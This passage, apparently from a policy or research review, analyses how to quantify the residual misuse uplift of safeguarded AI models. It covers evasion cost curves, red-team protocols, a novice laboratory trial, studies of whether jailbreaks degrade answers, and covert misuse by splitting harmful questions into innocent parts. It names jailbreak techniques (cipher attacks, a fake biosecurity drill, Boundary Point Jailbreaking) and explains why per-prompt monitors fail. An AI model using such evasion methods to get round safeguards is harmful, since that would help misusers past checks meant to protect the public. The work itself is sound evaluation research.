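Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this encourages developers to play down severity, since a universal jailbreak is embarrassing, and that fear of lawsuits may discourage them from acknowledging reports at all. These motives are plausible but haven't been demonstrated. People who find jailbreaks have an incentive to overstate severity, because a severe finding brings them more money and recognition. The incentives on both sides are reasons to have an outsider grade the reports.

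Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want other developers to help extend it to other dangerous domains. They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected companies at once, and let the finder publish after a limited period for repairs. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, but it works only if developers choose to take part.

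The waiting period before publication needs care because the jailbreak may keep working for anyone else who finds it in the meantime. In software security the wait traditionally lasts a few months, longer than the one month that Clymer and colleagues allow for a repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want the clearinghouse to publish how many jailbreaks it receives for each model, how severe they are and how long repairs take. A developer could then base the repair limit on measured repair times instead of assuming one month.

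## Residual uplift: how it is calculated from evasion effort

Hours, dollars and repair times describe obstacles in a misuser's way, whereas the developer's claim concerns harm. Residual uplift can be expressed in units of harm, as the expected harm per year with the safeguarded model available, minus the expected harm per year if the model were unavailable. The developer's claim is true if the difference is below the threshold T. (Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, uses a similar name for a change in benchmark scores, and expressly does not claim to measure a reduction in risk.)

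Clymer and colleagues calculate residual uplift from red-team results using an "uplift model". The AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write the paper, presents the model as one possible way to estimate risk from safeguard tests.

### From attempts to expected harm

The calculation starts with a world in which the model is unavailable. Threat specialists estimate four things:

- a, the number of attempts per year, where an attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in a particular way
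- D, the expected damage if an attempt succeeds
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that people invest before they succeed or give up
- p_none(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model after t days of work

The expected harm per year is then

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across all attempters. It weights the chance of success for each length of time by the share of attempters who invest that long.

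In the paper, this formula contains the success curve for the unguarded model instead of p_none. That appears to be a misprint, because the paper defines R(none) as the risk with no assistant deployed. The printed version would give the unguarded model an uplift of zero.

For the model without safeguards, the specialists replace p_none(t) with p_pre(t), a higher curve that they estimate with the help of capability tests. For the model with safeguards they use a third curve, p_post(t). The residual uplift is

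U = R(post) − R(none)

The values of a, D and f(t) are the same in every case, so the model can affect harm only by changing how fast an attempter's chance of success grows. The same formula can account for defences outside the AI system. If hardened infrastructure halves the damage from each successful attack, for example, the uplift halves too.

### How safeguards shift the success curve

Nobody measures p_post directly. Clymer and colleagues derive it from p_pre by assuming that safeguards cost the attacker time and do nothing else. Let Q be the number of harmful requests per day that a novice would make to the unguarded model, and let E(r) be the evasion cost curve, the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards. An attacker who has had r requests answered has done r/Q days of project work and spent a further E(r) days on evasion, so

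p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose Q is three requests a day and the attacker needs five days in total to get 30 requests past the safeguards. With the unguarded model, 30 requests correspond to ten days of work. With the safeguarded model, the attacker needs ten plus five, or 15, days to reach the same chance of success. Repeating this calculation for every r stretches the whole p_pre curve to the right.

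If evading the safeguards takes longer than the model's answers would save, a sensible attacker won't use the model. The equations are needed only when evasion uses up part, but not all, of the time saved.

### Measuring the evasion cost curve

Threat specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the attack, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards does not see these requests, since it might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to red-teamers, the developer substitutes safer ones and has to justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on both. If there are too many routes to harm to cover, the specialists can pick tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless, because anyone who can't get help with those probably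 can't get help with the rest.

Each red-teamer then tries to get the requests answered. She may reword a request, split it up, or assemble an answer from several conversations. A grader scores the result from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The red-teamer sees her score and may try again, at most once every five minutes, and moves on when the score is high enough. Each red-teamer's results are plotted as a curve of time spent against number of requests fulfilled.

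A real attacker lacks this feedback and needs answers in the order his project requires, whereas a red-teamer can start with the easiest requests. Both differences make the measured curve lower than a comparable attacker's would be, so it errs on the side of caution. For a more realistic curve, a developer can penalise wrong submissions heavily or fix the order of the requests, though either change gives up some of this safety margin.

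An unmotivated red-teamer biases the curve in the other direction, because her slow progress makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a bonus for raising the risk estimate, dropping those who do much worse than the others, and not hiring anyone who owns shares in the developer.

The developer combines the individual curves into a distribution and extends it beyond the range the test covered. This can easily mislead, because if nobody found a universal jailbreak during the test, the curves may rise steadily to the end, and extending them in a straight line assumes that nobody will ever find one. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because they consider this extrapolation so difficult.

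### A separate test for bans

Repeatedly banning a red-teamer's account during the main test would leave her less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. The developer instead leaves her account open, tells her whenever she would have been banned, and adds time to her total.

A second red team determines how much time to add by looking for ways to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use, such as buying a stolen identity. The developer needs to run this test only once for each set of identity checks.

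Suppose a red-teamer gets ten requests answered in 12 hours and triggers four bans, and the second team needs five hours to open each new account. Replacing the four banned accounts adds 20 hours, so at ten requests her curve reaches 32 hours instead of 12.

This calculation leaves out money. In the earlier example of bans, each new account cost the attacker $50 but hardly any time, so the bans would barely raise the curve, even though a novice could not afford 1,000 accounts. A developer who relies on the price of accounts would have to check separately whether the attacker could afford them, or convert the money into the hours a novice would work to earn it.

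### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, ten people attempt an attack each year, and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. Six work on it for 30 days, three for 90 days and one for 300 days. Each day of work adds 0.00005 to the chance of success without AI and 0.0004 with the unguarded model.

Without AI, someone who invests 30 days has a 30 × 0.00005 = 0.0015 chance of success. Six such people cause 6 × 1,000 × 0.0015 = 9 units of expected harm. The other entries follow in the same way:

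| Situation | Harm from six 30-day attempts | Harm from three 90-day attempts | Harm from one 300-day attempt | Total harm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 9 | 13.5 | 15 | 37.5 | – |
| Unguarded model | 72 | 108 | 120 | 300 | 262.5 |
| Evasion doubles the time for every request | 36 | 54 | 60 | 150 | 112.5 |
| Evasion costs 20 days once | 24 | 84 | 112 | 220 | 182.5 |
| A working jailbreak is free | 72 | 108 | 120 | 300 | 262.5 |

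If evasion doubles the time for every request, 30 days of effort yield 15 days of progress. If the attacker needs 20 days to find a universal jailbreak and then spends no further time on evasion, 30 days yield 10 days of progress, but 300 days yield 280. If he can copy a working jailbreak from a forum without effort, E(r) is zero for him and the safeguards have no effect on harm.

If attackers in this example found a universal jailbreak as quickly as the UK AI Security Institute's experts, in seven hours or about one working day, the uplift would fall only from 262.5 to 258.5. For this attack, a safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break is a useful barrier only to the extent that novices are much slower than experts.

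The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose a competitor's freely available model already adds 0.0002 per day to the chance of success. The harm without the developer's model is then 150, and the safeguard that doubles the time leaves an uplift of zero instead of 112.5. Some methods, including the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), instead use a baseline of attackers who make negligible or no use of AI. An uplift figure means little unless its author states the baseline.

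### The shape of the curve

With three requests a day, the doubling safeguard and the one-off search both take attackers 20 days for 60 requests. A test that stopped at 60 requests and reported only the total would rate them equal. But the one-off search leaves an uplift of 182.5, compared with 112.5 for the doubling safeguard, because patient attackers spread the search time over hundreds of requests. The search would have to take about 49 days to bring the uplift down to 112.5.

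The order reverses if attackers are impatient. If all ten people spent 30 days, the one-off search would leave an uplift of 25 and the doubling safeguard would leave 45. So even the whole curve doesn't show which safeguard is better without an estimate of how long attackers persist.

Suppose the developer fixes each universal jailbreak after the attacker has used it for 20 days, and the attacker then has to spend another 20 days searching for a new one. The flat part of the curve becomes a staircase, and the uplift falls from 182.5 to 90.5, provided the attacker has to find each jailbreak himself.

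A simpler method uses a single multiplier in place of the curve. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm that AI adds to cyberattacks and multiply it by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights. They calculate that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public-API level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. They call their inputs illustrative and don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve this reduction. To find out whether any do, an auditor would need figures on how often identity checks accept the wrong person, how often attackers get round monitoring, and how well the model resists jailbreaks.

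A multiplier suits safeguards that slow every request by the same proportion. In the worked example, the doubling safeguard leaves 43% of the unguarded uplift whether attackers spend 30 days or 300. The one-off search leaves 70% with the original mix of attackers but only 24% if they all give up after 30 days, so a multiplier measured for it on one group of attackers would be wrong for another.

### Where the equation needs correction

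Three details of the equation for p_post can make a safeguard look better than it is.

One problem is that the equation lets p_post fall below p_none. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find, or 125 working days. By the equation, the nine people who spend 90 days or less have no chance of success because they never finish their search. Only the tenth causes any harm, 70 units, which gives an uplift of 32.5. But the nine could have worked without the model. Setting each attempter's chance of success to at least p_none adds 22.5 units of harm and raises the uplift to 55. For a search of 250 days, the uncorrected equation gives an uplift of −17.5, which would mean that the model reduces harm by wasting attackers' time. Some attackers may waste their time this way, but a cautious risk argument can't depend on it.

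Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable because people differ in how long they take, but the equation also needs a single value for it. Using the average ignores the chance that someone finds a jailbreak sooner. If the search takes 125 days on average but has the same chance of ending on any day, someone who spends 90 days on it has about a 51% chance of finding the jailbreak in time. If it always took exactly 125 days, that person would never succeed. Averaging over these outcomes, with the same minimum chance for each attempter as before, gives an uplift of about 92 instead of 55. A developer can avoid the error by solving the equation separately for each possible curve and then averaging the harm.

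A cautious developer needs a high request rate Q for the repair schedule and a low one for the equation. Clymer and colleagues advise setting Q at an upper bound to keep the argument cautious. This is right for the repair schedule in their test, where the developer repairs the safeguards after each day's worth of answers, because a higher rate gives the red team more answers before each repair. In the equation, however, a higher rate lowers the calculated uplift. Suppose each request takes a third of a day to get past the safeguards. At three requests a day, evasion doubles the attacker's time and the uplift is 112.5. At six a day, evasion triples it and the uplift falls to 62.5, although neither the safeguards nor the unguarded success curve has changed.

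### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative.

1. A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed. Faster attacks don't count as attempts, so the model understates the harm wherever they are possible. A capable assistant may itself shorten a project to less than two weeks.

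2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time. This understates the harm if the model attracts people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, and overstates it if fear of being reported deters them. In the example with the doubling safeguard, 15 attempts instead of ten would raise the uplift from 112.5 to 187.5. Simply setting a at 15 gives only 168.75, because it also raises the baseline. A developer who wants to cover a 50% increase this way has to raise a by two thirds. Uneven timing doesn't change the yearly average, but it could change how quickly risk climbs after the safeguards collapse.

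3. Attempts are independent. Shared luck alone wouldn't alter the expected harm, which is a sum of averages. It would make the harm vary more from year to year. The assumption understates the harm if attackers learn from one another, and overstates it if the first attack puts the authorities on guard against the next.

4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires. This understates the harm if the assistant also makes a successful attack more destructive, since D is the same with and without it. Other models are more flexible. Anterola and colleagues let AI change the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each, though their main calculation holds the damage fixed.

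5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to the unguarded model. A real attacker adapts. He can save the assistant for questions he can't answer elsewhere and skip those that the safeguards defend best. He then spends less time on evasion than E(r) implies, so the model probably understates the harm.

6. Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain nothing from more. This understates the harm if someone who finds a jailbreak on Monday can collect a month's answers before the developer repairs it on Tuesday.

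These assumptions mostly underestimate harm, so the developer has to compensate when choosing the inputs. Estimates of a, D and p_pre should be on the high side, and estimates of p_none and E(r) on the low side. The baseline is easy to get wrong because overstating what people can do without the model seems pessimistic but makes the model look safer.

### Uncertain inputs

Clymer and colleagues believe that even a toy model with uncertain inputs is generally more useful than none, but they advise caution when the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. A developer also can't simply choose the most pessimistic value for every input, because an evaluation that keeps raising false alarms burdens the company for no benefit and may lose credibility.

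Errors in a and D multiply. If the true values could each be three times higher or lower than the estimates, the uplift of 112.5 could be anything from 12.5 to about 1,010. A developer with a threshold of 200 could not then tell whether the uplift was above or below it, even with a perfectly measured evasion curve.

Other risk models for AI have the same difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that small changes to poorly known inputs can change the result a lot. Engineers can check flood models against past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models concern haven't happened. The baseline is also becoming harder to observe, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that outsiders can't see.

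Jackson and colleagues also criticise the common practice of treating a model's inputs as independent. In the example, suppose the doubling safeguard works against nine attempters, but the person willing to spend 300 days also knows where to get a free jailbreak. That one person raises the uplift from 112.5 to 172.5. If more persistent attempters also tend to be better at evasion, an evasion curve averaged over all attempters will understate the harm.

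One way to handle the uncertainty is to replace each single estimate with a range. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, experts estimate how much AI changes each factor, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from their estimates to produce a distribution of possible harm. That method could include an evasion curve as another uncertain factor. Its companion paper on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), doesn't include one and assumes that attackers already have access to the model's capabilities, so its estimates describe harm without effective safeguards.

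Comparisons between safeguards are less sensitive to some of these unknowns. The doubling safeguard leaves 43% of the unguarded uplift whatever the values of a and D, because both cancel out of the ratio. That ratio may be enough for a developer choosing which safeguard to build, but the claim about T requires the absolute amount of harm, which depends on a and D.

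## Residual uplift: what can be measured

The worked example above used invented values for an attacker's chances of success with and without the model. To defend a real claim about T, a developer needs observations that support those values. Ideally, the developer would directly observe what difference the guarded model makes.

People use the word "uplift" for several measurements. The uplift of the unguarded model is the difference in performance between people who have the model with its safeguards off and people who don't have it. Uplift through a jailbreak may be smaller, because getting past the safeguards takes time and can make the answers worse. A misuser also gains, without a jailbreak, from answers the safeguards were never meant to stop, such as ordinary laboratory technique. Residual uplift includes both gains. The unguarded model's uplift is roughly a ceiling on residual uplift,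 since a misuser could get the same answers from the unguarded model.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the largest experiment on novices in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, it paid 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a laboratory for eight weeks. It gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with every known AI tool blocked, including the AI summaries in search results.

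The tasks imitated how a laboratory builds a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. For the main outcome, participants had to grow human cells, assemble two rings of DNA, and get cells to produce a harmless virus. They were given no protocols and had to choose reagents from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, but the gap could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The gap was clearer among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, where 79.7% succeeded with the models and 62.5% without.

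Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed every step except the final step of assembling the DNA. In the cell task, people with models succeeded about six days sooner. The uplift model by Clymer and colleagues assumes that an assistant helps by saving time, and these results fit that assumption better than the main outcome does. If the study had run longer than eight weeks, the people who had got further might have finished more often.

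The trial measures something close to uplift without safeguards. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the tasks were harmless, so any refusal training still in place probably had little effect. The result therefore suggests how much a misuser could have gained without safeguards, but it can't show how much the safeguards of mid-2025 would have reduced that gain.

### What the interval allows

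So few people finished that the main comparison is largely inconclusive. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success.

The study also pooled all five tasks, including pipetting and measuring RNA, in a statistical analysis that wasn't planned in advance. It estimates that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, the models probably help (the probability is 85.5%), but probably by less than a factor of three on average.

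That is useful to know, because it counts against claims that models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists. But a guarantee needs the top of the interval, and the top is far from the middle. In the worked example above, attackers without any model cause 37.5 units of expected harm a year. If the ratio for a typical task also held for a whole attack, the unguarded model would have these effects:

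| Ratio | Harm with the unguarded model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 (bottom of the interval) | 27.75 | −9.75 |
| 1.42 (central estimate) | 53.25 | 15.75 |
| 2.62 (top of the interval) | 98.25 | 60.75 |

With a threshold of 30 units, the developer could release the model without any safeguards if the central estimate were correct, but the uplift at the top of the interval is twice the threshold. At the bottom of the interval the uplift is negative, which would mean that the model makes the world safer.

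The ratio for a whole attack may also differ from the ratio for a single task. If the ratios for separate tasks multiplied, three tasks at 1.42 each would give 2.86. The pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks is only 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35, partly because the models helped with some tasks more than others. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, steps that Hong and colleagues left out.

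The difficulty is worse in absolute terms. The observed difference in the main outcome was a drop of 1.4 percentage points, but the standard 95% interval runs from a drop of about 10 points to a rise of about 7. In the earlier example, with ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per success, raising the chance of success by one in a thousand added 100 expected deaths a year, so raising it by 7 points would add 7,000. The true figure would be lower because completing laboratory tasks is only part of an attack, but the trial can't show how much lower.

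A larger trial would help only up to a point. Under the formula Hong and colleagues used to plan their trial, each group would need about 350 people to detect a doubling from 6.6%, about 1,600 to detect a ratio of 1.42, and about a million to detect a rise of 0.1 percentage points. Catastrophic risk can depend on differences as small as the last one, which no laboratory trial will detect. A trial can still support a risk argument by measuring the large effects on single steps, which threat specialists can use to estimate the small effect on the whole process.

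### Newer models and newer studies

New models also come out faster than anyone can run such a trial. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and proposes a trial about every six months to check the quick tests that developers run on each model in between. If a trial shows that a released model is more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer can tighten its safeguards, but only if it still controls the model.

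He also doesn't know whether trials overstate or understate real uplift. A trial measures the model together with the user's skill at using it. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined one for signs of what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might learn to use a model better over several months. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more heavily did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

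One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that text can't convey. An analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, suggests that the models' mistakes also contributed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, one of the trial's authors also described answers that came quickly and looked plausible but were wrong.

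The distinction affects how long the result stays valid. A better model can't give a novice manual skill, but it can recommend the right fragments, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A developer who cites the trial as evidence about a model released in 2026 assumes that this improvement makes no difference in the laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and in some cases experts. On a test of virology troubleshooting, according to Hindustan Times, novices with models scored 28%, experts without them scored 22%, and the latest models scored 55–61% on their own. The novices evidently failed to draw out much of what the models could do, so even on computer-based tasks,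 a model's own score overstates how much it helps a beginner.

The novices in that study used models with their ordinary safeguards, so it came closer to measuring residual uplift than the laboratory trial did. But safeguards mostly don't apply to questions of this kind. In a separate test, two Claude models from 2024 and 2025 answered more than 99.9% of the questions in a well-known dataset on dangerous knowledge. If the questions Zhang and colleagues used were similar, their result measures the help a misuser gets from permitted answers and provides little evidence of how safeguards perform on requests they are supposed to stop.

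In principle, a trial could measure residual uplift directly by adding a third group with a guarded model. If the tasks were harmless, the safeguards would not block them, so the third group would do as well as the group with the unguarded model and the safeguards would look useless. Dangerous tasks would trigger the safeguards, but no ethics board would let novices attempt them. The organisers could instead retrain the safeguards to block the harmless tasks and check whether participants got round them. The developer would then have to show that the retrained safeguards resemble the real ones and that the harmless tasks resemble the dangerous ones.

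### Whether jailbreaks spoil the answers

Researchers have used that method on written questions to measure how much a jailbreak degrades a model's answers. If the degradation were large and reliable, a developer could count it as extra protection, because an attacker who got past the safeguards would reach a worse model than the one the developer tested.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They told some models not to answer questions about mathematics or biology, and trained others to refuse them. For a third version they left the model alone and rewrote school arithmetic so that it concerned bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the model's own refusal training. They then attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers. The loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, is

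(original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

where jailbroken accuracy counts only the questions that the model actually answered. This separates the quality of the answers from the success of the attack.

The largest loss of accuracy in Nikolić and colleagues' main experiment was 91%. It came from an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target answers. The target, the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, normally solves about 94% of these arithmetic problems, but under this attack it solved fewer than one in ten. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions. Telling the model to ignore the ban didn't reduce accuracy, so the refusals themselves hadn't damaged its abilities. There was no clear link between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced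 accuracy, and larger models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones.

A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, reached a different conclusion about capable models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured their accuracy on five sets of harmless biology questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and professional red-teamers, and 19 of the 28 hide the text in a cipher. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a careful attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it was allowed to reason at length.

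The two studies can both be right, because they used different attacks. Greater ability helps when a model has to decode a question written in cipher. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. But if an attack rewrites the question and loses a necessary detail, a more capable model can't restore it, which may be why size made no difference in the earlier study.

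An attacker chooses his jailbreak, so the average matters less to a risk argument than the best available one. Zhu and colleagues also checked which jailbreaks get 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, on the three models that have them:

| Jailbreak | Harmful prompts that got past the classifier | Accuracy lost on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | Under 5% |
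| A fake biosecurity drill | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
| A cipher based on number sequences | 52–92% | About a third |
| Most of the others | Close to none | Varies widely |

Boundary Point Jailbreaking is the UK AI Security Institute's automated attack that sets off many classifier flags while it searches. It finds a string of text that fools the classifier when placed in front of a question. The question stays the same, and the model can apparently ignore the string and answer normally. Strings that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did no more damage to the answers.

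Some evidence favors the developer. Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on questions that need several steps of reasoning than on questions of fact, and in a preliminary test on a longer task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. Small losses could also add up over a project. If an attacker needed 50 correct answers and any error meant failure, losing 2% of accuracy on each answer would cut the chance of success to 36% of what it was (0.98^50), and losing 7.7% would cut it to about 2%. But an attacker can ask again, compare answers and notice that an experiment has failed, so this calculation is close to the best case for the developer.

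Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. That seems right, although their evidence comes from one family of models and from harmless questions. Their results also support a simplification in the uplift equations, which assume that a request that gets through is answered as well as it would be by the unguarded model. For a capable model and a good jailbreak, this assumption slightly overstates the residual uplift.

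### Harm assembled from innocent-looking questions

A misuser may not need a jailbreak. In January 2025 a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a hotel in Las Vegas after using ChatGPT in his preparations. According to press reports, he had asked about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but had not asked directly how to build a bomb. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, use this case to argue that safety tests measure the wrong thing. A test of whether a model refuses an openly harmful request can't detect a harmful project split across many ordinary requests.

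To measure this, they define misuse uplift as a difference between two success rates on a set of harmful tasks T (here T stands for tasks, and not for the harm threshold):

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

The first term is the share of tasks that an attacker completes with help from a strong model that has safeguards. The second is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes when asked directly. If the weak model can already complete every task, the strong one adds nothing, however easily an attacker can bypass its safeguards.

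The questions have to be hard enough for uplift to show. Brown and colleagues had a language model write 4,800 harmful multiple-choice questions. They kept the ones that guarded models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and several strong models answered the same way. This left only 50 biology questions. In the attack, a small open-weight model breaks each question into innocent-looking parts, asks the strong model about each part, and works out the final answer from the replies.

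GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the 50 questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best ordinary jailbreak raised that to 18.7%, and splitting the questions raised it to 50.6%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting did about as well as the best jailbreak (46.0% and 46.7%). Splitting therefore had the largest advantage over ordinary jailbreaks on the model that resisted them best.

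The uplift is smaller than these percentages suggest. The weak model scored close to what guessing would give, which is 25% if each question has four options. Measured from that 25%, the uplift from GPT-5 is about 26 percentage points. Asking GPT-5 directly has a negative uplift, because an attacker would score higher by guessing.

The measured uplift also depends heavily on how Brown and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that weak models get wrong, so the benchmark shows that splitting can work, but not how much of a real project consists of such questions. They also treated an answer as correct if models agreed on it. Even an attacker who picks the right option on a test is still a long way from a working weapon.

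Still, the result shows a gap in the other two ways of stating a safeguard's strength. A block rate measures how many harmful queries are blocked, and none of the parts looks harmful. If a tester included them, the safeguards would have to block questions that students ask every day, and those blocks would normally count as false positives. A search for a universal jailbreak also misses the parts, because the attacker doesn't bypass any safeguard by asking them. A developer could truthfully report a block rate of 98.7% on these questions and no universal jailbreak, even though an attacker obtained half of the answers. The evasion cost curve handles this better, because it counts a request answered in pieces as answered.

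Filters that examine one prompt at a time do poorly against this method. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a freely available safety classifier, on parts of harmful questions mixed with parts of harmless ones. It rated a harmful part as more suspicious than a harmless one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 76%. A larger model given each user's most suspicious prompts together reached 86%. An attacker could still make it less accurate by adding many innocent questions or spreading the project over several accounts.

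Such a monitor would also have to be far more accurate to be usable on its own. Suppose ten of a service's million users are attackers, and the monitor catches eight of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would then flag about 10,000 innocent people.

### The moving baseline

The baseline for an uplift figure also changes whenever another tool appears. On Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity, the same model output in the Log4Shell example counts as serious in December 2021 but as nothing today.

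Anthropic has built the same comparison into the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The classifiers should block searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and may allow searches for vulnerabilities that those models can easily find. If a rival releases a better model, some forbidden requests become permitted. A tester still using the old list of forbidden requests would then record a lower block rate, even though the developer had only stopped blocking things that attackers could get elsewhere.

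Open-weight models permanently raise the baseline, because nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded or make them keep its safeguards on. In the test by Brown and colleagues, if an open-weight model scored 45% instead of 25%, GPT-5's uplift would fall from about 26 points to about 6. The attacker would still get half of the answers right, so the danger would be just as great, but less of it would be attributable to GPT-5.

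The baseline can also fall. Attackers' main alternative to a developer's model may be a rival's model with weak safeguards. If the rival strengthens those safeguards, attackers lose that alternative, and the residual uplift from the developer's model rises even though the developer has changed nothing. The developer would then have to revise its safety case.

Hong and colleagues chose the simplest baseline by blocking every AI tool for the comparison group. This measures what AI in general adds, but a developer releasing a new model needs to know what it adds to the models already available. Measuring that would require giving the comparison group access to those models. METR's post suggests that this is feasible, since most of the cost of a trial is fixed and adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place.

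The choice between these baselines is partly a question of responsibility. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and any one of these models would raise the yearly harm in the worked example from 37.5 to 150 units. Each model has zero uplift if the baseline includes the other two, so each company could argue that its safeguards hardly matter. Yet together the three models add 112.5 units compared with a world that has none of them.

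## What developers, evaluators and standards state today

The large developers agree on which safeguards to use but not on how to state their strength. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum noted that all its members' safety frameworks mention refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs. It did not say which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers were still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with a published safety policy when Anthropic's was still at version 2.2.

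Developers make promises in these policies before they build a model, and report results in the system cards and model cards that accompany its release. If a developer reports a block rate of 95% but didn't promise a figure in advance, outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

### xAI's limit of one answer in twenty

xAI once made an unusually precise promise. In its framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made it a condition of deployment that a model maintain "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The queries came from an internal benchmark of harmless and restricted questions in biology and chemistry, which xAI had developed with SecureBio. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on its basic refusal policy and set no such limit.

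This promises a block rate above 95%. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI didn't specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. Without jailbreaks, the limit is easy to meet and shows little. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests, Grok 4.5 answered only one of 144 plain biology and chemistry requests, even with ten tries at each. That is well under the limit of one in twenty, yet FAR.AI put the cost of a universal chemistry jailbreak at about $102.

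Even if the limit also covered jailbreaks, it would not show whether the failures are spread out, as with safeguard A, or concentrated, as with B. At one success in twenty, an attacker who needs 50 answers must send about 1,000 queries in the first case and about 69 in the second.

One advantage of the limit was that it took few queries to check. If a model answers none of 59 restricted queries drawn at random, a tester can be 95% confident that it answers fewer than one in twenty of all such queries. However, the tester would need access to xAI's internal benchmark.

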